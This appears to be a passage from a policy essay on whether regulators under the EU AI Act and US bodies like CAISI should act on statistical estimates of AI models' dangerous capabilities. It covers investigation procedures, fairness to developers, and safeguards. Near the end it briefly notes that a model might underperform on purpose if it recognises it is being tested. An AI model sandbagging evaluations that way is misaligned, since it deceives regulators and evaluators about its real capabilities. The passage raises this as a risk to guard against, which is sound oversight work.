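In the EU, an estimate could matter most at the start of an investigation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, an independent scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard, and a well-founded estimate of a 31% chance of a dangerous score might well meet it.

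Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate a model with systemic risk. It can also evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The official could therefore start with an estimate, then move to an alert, a request for information and finally a test, with better evidence at each stage.

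The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model through a programming interface, or access to its source code or weights. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and for other access too. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation enters into force.

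The same regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs both a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. A high predicted score would not normally be an infringement in itself. Failing to notify the Commission or to assess the risk could be, and the estimate might then help show why the matter was urgent. This standard matches the ranking above, in which an estimate alone can support a test but can support restrictions only with other evidence.

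#### Capability estimates in the United States

CAISI publishes estimates for models it has tested. It uses the ECI's formula with every slope set to 1, and applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. A 400-point increase on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task.

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model should therefore succeed about 24% of the time. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the two models looked about equal. An official who relied on those benchmarks would have judged V4 Pro to be two months behind the frontier, but CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on the results.

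CAISI's report also contains a small example of official prediction. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the puzzles in CTF-Archive, and CAISI used those answers to calculate a full score of 32%, which the report marks as an estimate. This doesn't support predicting the score of a model that has attempted nothing, because CAISI had the target model's own answers from the same benchmark. The Kimi K3 estimate shows how having less data makes a prediction less certain. It rested on ExploitBench alone, and the two institutes gave it a wider interval than any other model's.

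The shaded region around the trend line in CAISI's charts is a confidence band for the line itself, so the next model from an unfamiliar developer can easily fall outside it.

### The case for and against acting on an estimate

The main advantage of an estimate is that it requires no access to the model. A regulator may have no other evidence about a model that is unreleased or that its developer uses only internally. An estimate also takes minutes, so the regulator can make one for every new model and send testers to the most worrying cases.

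An estimate has less of an advantage over testing once a model is available. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, and CAISI's fuller report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release. Computing costs are also low. UK AISI reported a cost of about $85 for one full attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at its simulated network attack, so ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. Skilled staff and time are scarcer. The *Code of Practice* suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and a rushed test can miss abilities that a more patient attacker would find. Even so, an official who could have a preliminary test result in a week needs a strong reason to restrict a model today based on an estimate.

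The most obvious objection is that this can be unfair. If A's model scores badly on a safety-relevant test and B's ordinary scores resemble A's, B faces extra scrutiny because of a competitor's result. B's estimate could even rise without any change to B's model, because the regulator added new models to the data. Companies in many industries accept the burden of a short test on the basis of statistical risk, but weeks of lost sales are harder to justify on that basis.

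An estimate could also weaken the incentive to make models safer. Suppose that B removes only dangerous biology from its training data, the kind of targeted method that the *Code of Practice* encourages, and its model matches A's in everything except the dangerous skill. A prediction from general capability would not reflect this difference. If regulators based restrictions on the prediction, B would have paid for the precaution and still be treated the same as a developer that took none.

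The opposite error, skipping a test for a model that is above the threshold, may be worse because nobody notices it at the time. Suppose a regulator skips tests for 50 models because each has only a 3% chance of being above the threshold. On average, one or two of them will be above it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is above it is 78%. The rule allows this risk when tests are expensive, but the regulator must not describe the 50 models as safe. A pooled prediction would miss a model whose developer trained it specifically for one dangerous skill.

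If high scores on certain benchmarks lead to a compulsory test, developers have a reason to stop publishing those scores, or to publish only results from a weak harness. The regulator can reduce this incentive by requiring a fixed set of results from every developer and, when some are missing, widening the interval but never lowering the estimate.

### Safeguards

A regulator that acts on estimates should publish the method, including the data, the model families in it and the date of the fit. Otherwise the developer under scrutiny cannot tell whether the regulator has confused its model with a related one or used a score from the wrong harness. Some of the data may be confidential to another developer. In proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission's 2026 regulation lets the outside lawyers and technical experts of the developer under scrutiny see unredacted documents on condition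 that they don't pass them on. But that right does not extend to the Commission's internal documents. If staff used an estimate to choose a developer for investigation and left the estimate out of their findings, the developer might never see it.

A regulator's decision should state the interval, the probability of exceeding the threshold, and how often the method's earlier intervals contained the actual score. The *Code of Practice* already asks developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set safety margins for their own models, and a regulator can reasonably hold itself to the same standard. The regulator should also specify the threshold before calculating the estimate, so that nobody can adjust one to suit the other.

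B should be able to rebut the estimate by taking the test. Under Article 52, developers can contest the compute presumption with arguments, but they must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation. That is too slow when the decision rests on a prediction and a test takes about a month. A better rule would end interim conditions automatically after, say, 30 working days unless a test result supports them, provided that B has given the testers proper access. The 2026 regulation guarantees developers at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings in proceedings that could lead to a fine, but its provision on urgent interim measures sets no minimum time for a reply.

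A rebuttal test needs protection against manipulation because B gains from a low score. B could offer a weakened version of the model, or the model might underperform if it recognises the test. Independent testers should choose the harness and have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The 2026 regulation directs the Commission to check whether its experts have had contracts with the developer, or any other developer, during at least the previous 12 months. Under such conditions, the right to rebut also helps the regulator, because B can use it only by granting the access the official originally lacked.

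The regulator should also test a few randomly chosen models with low estimates. Otherwise it will collect results mainly for models it already suspected and never learn how many dangerous ones the method has missed. Each random test also adds a comparable score for another developer's model, and such scores are what cross-family prediction of dangerous capabilities lacks most.
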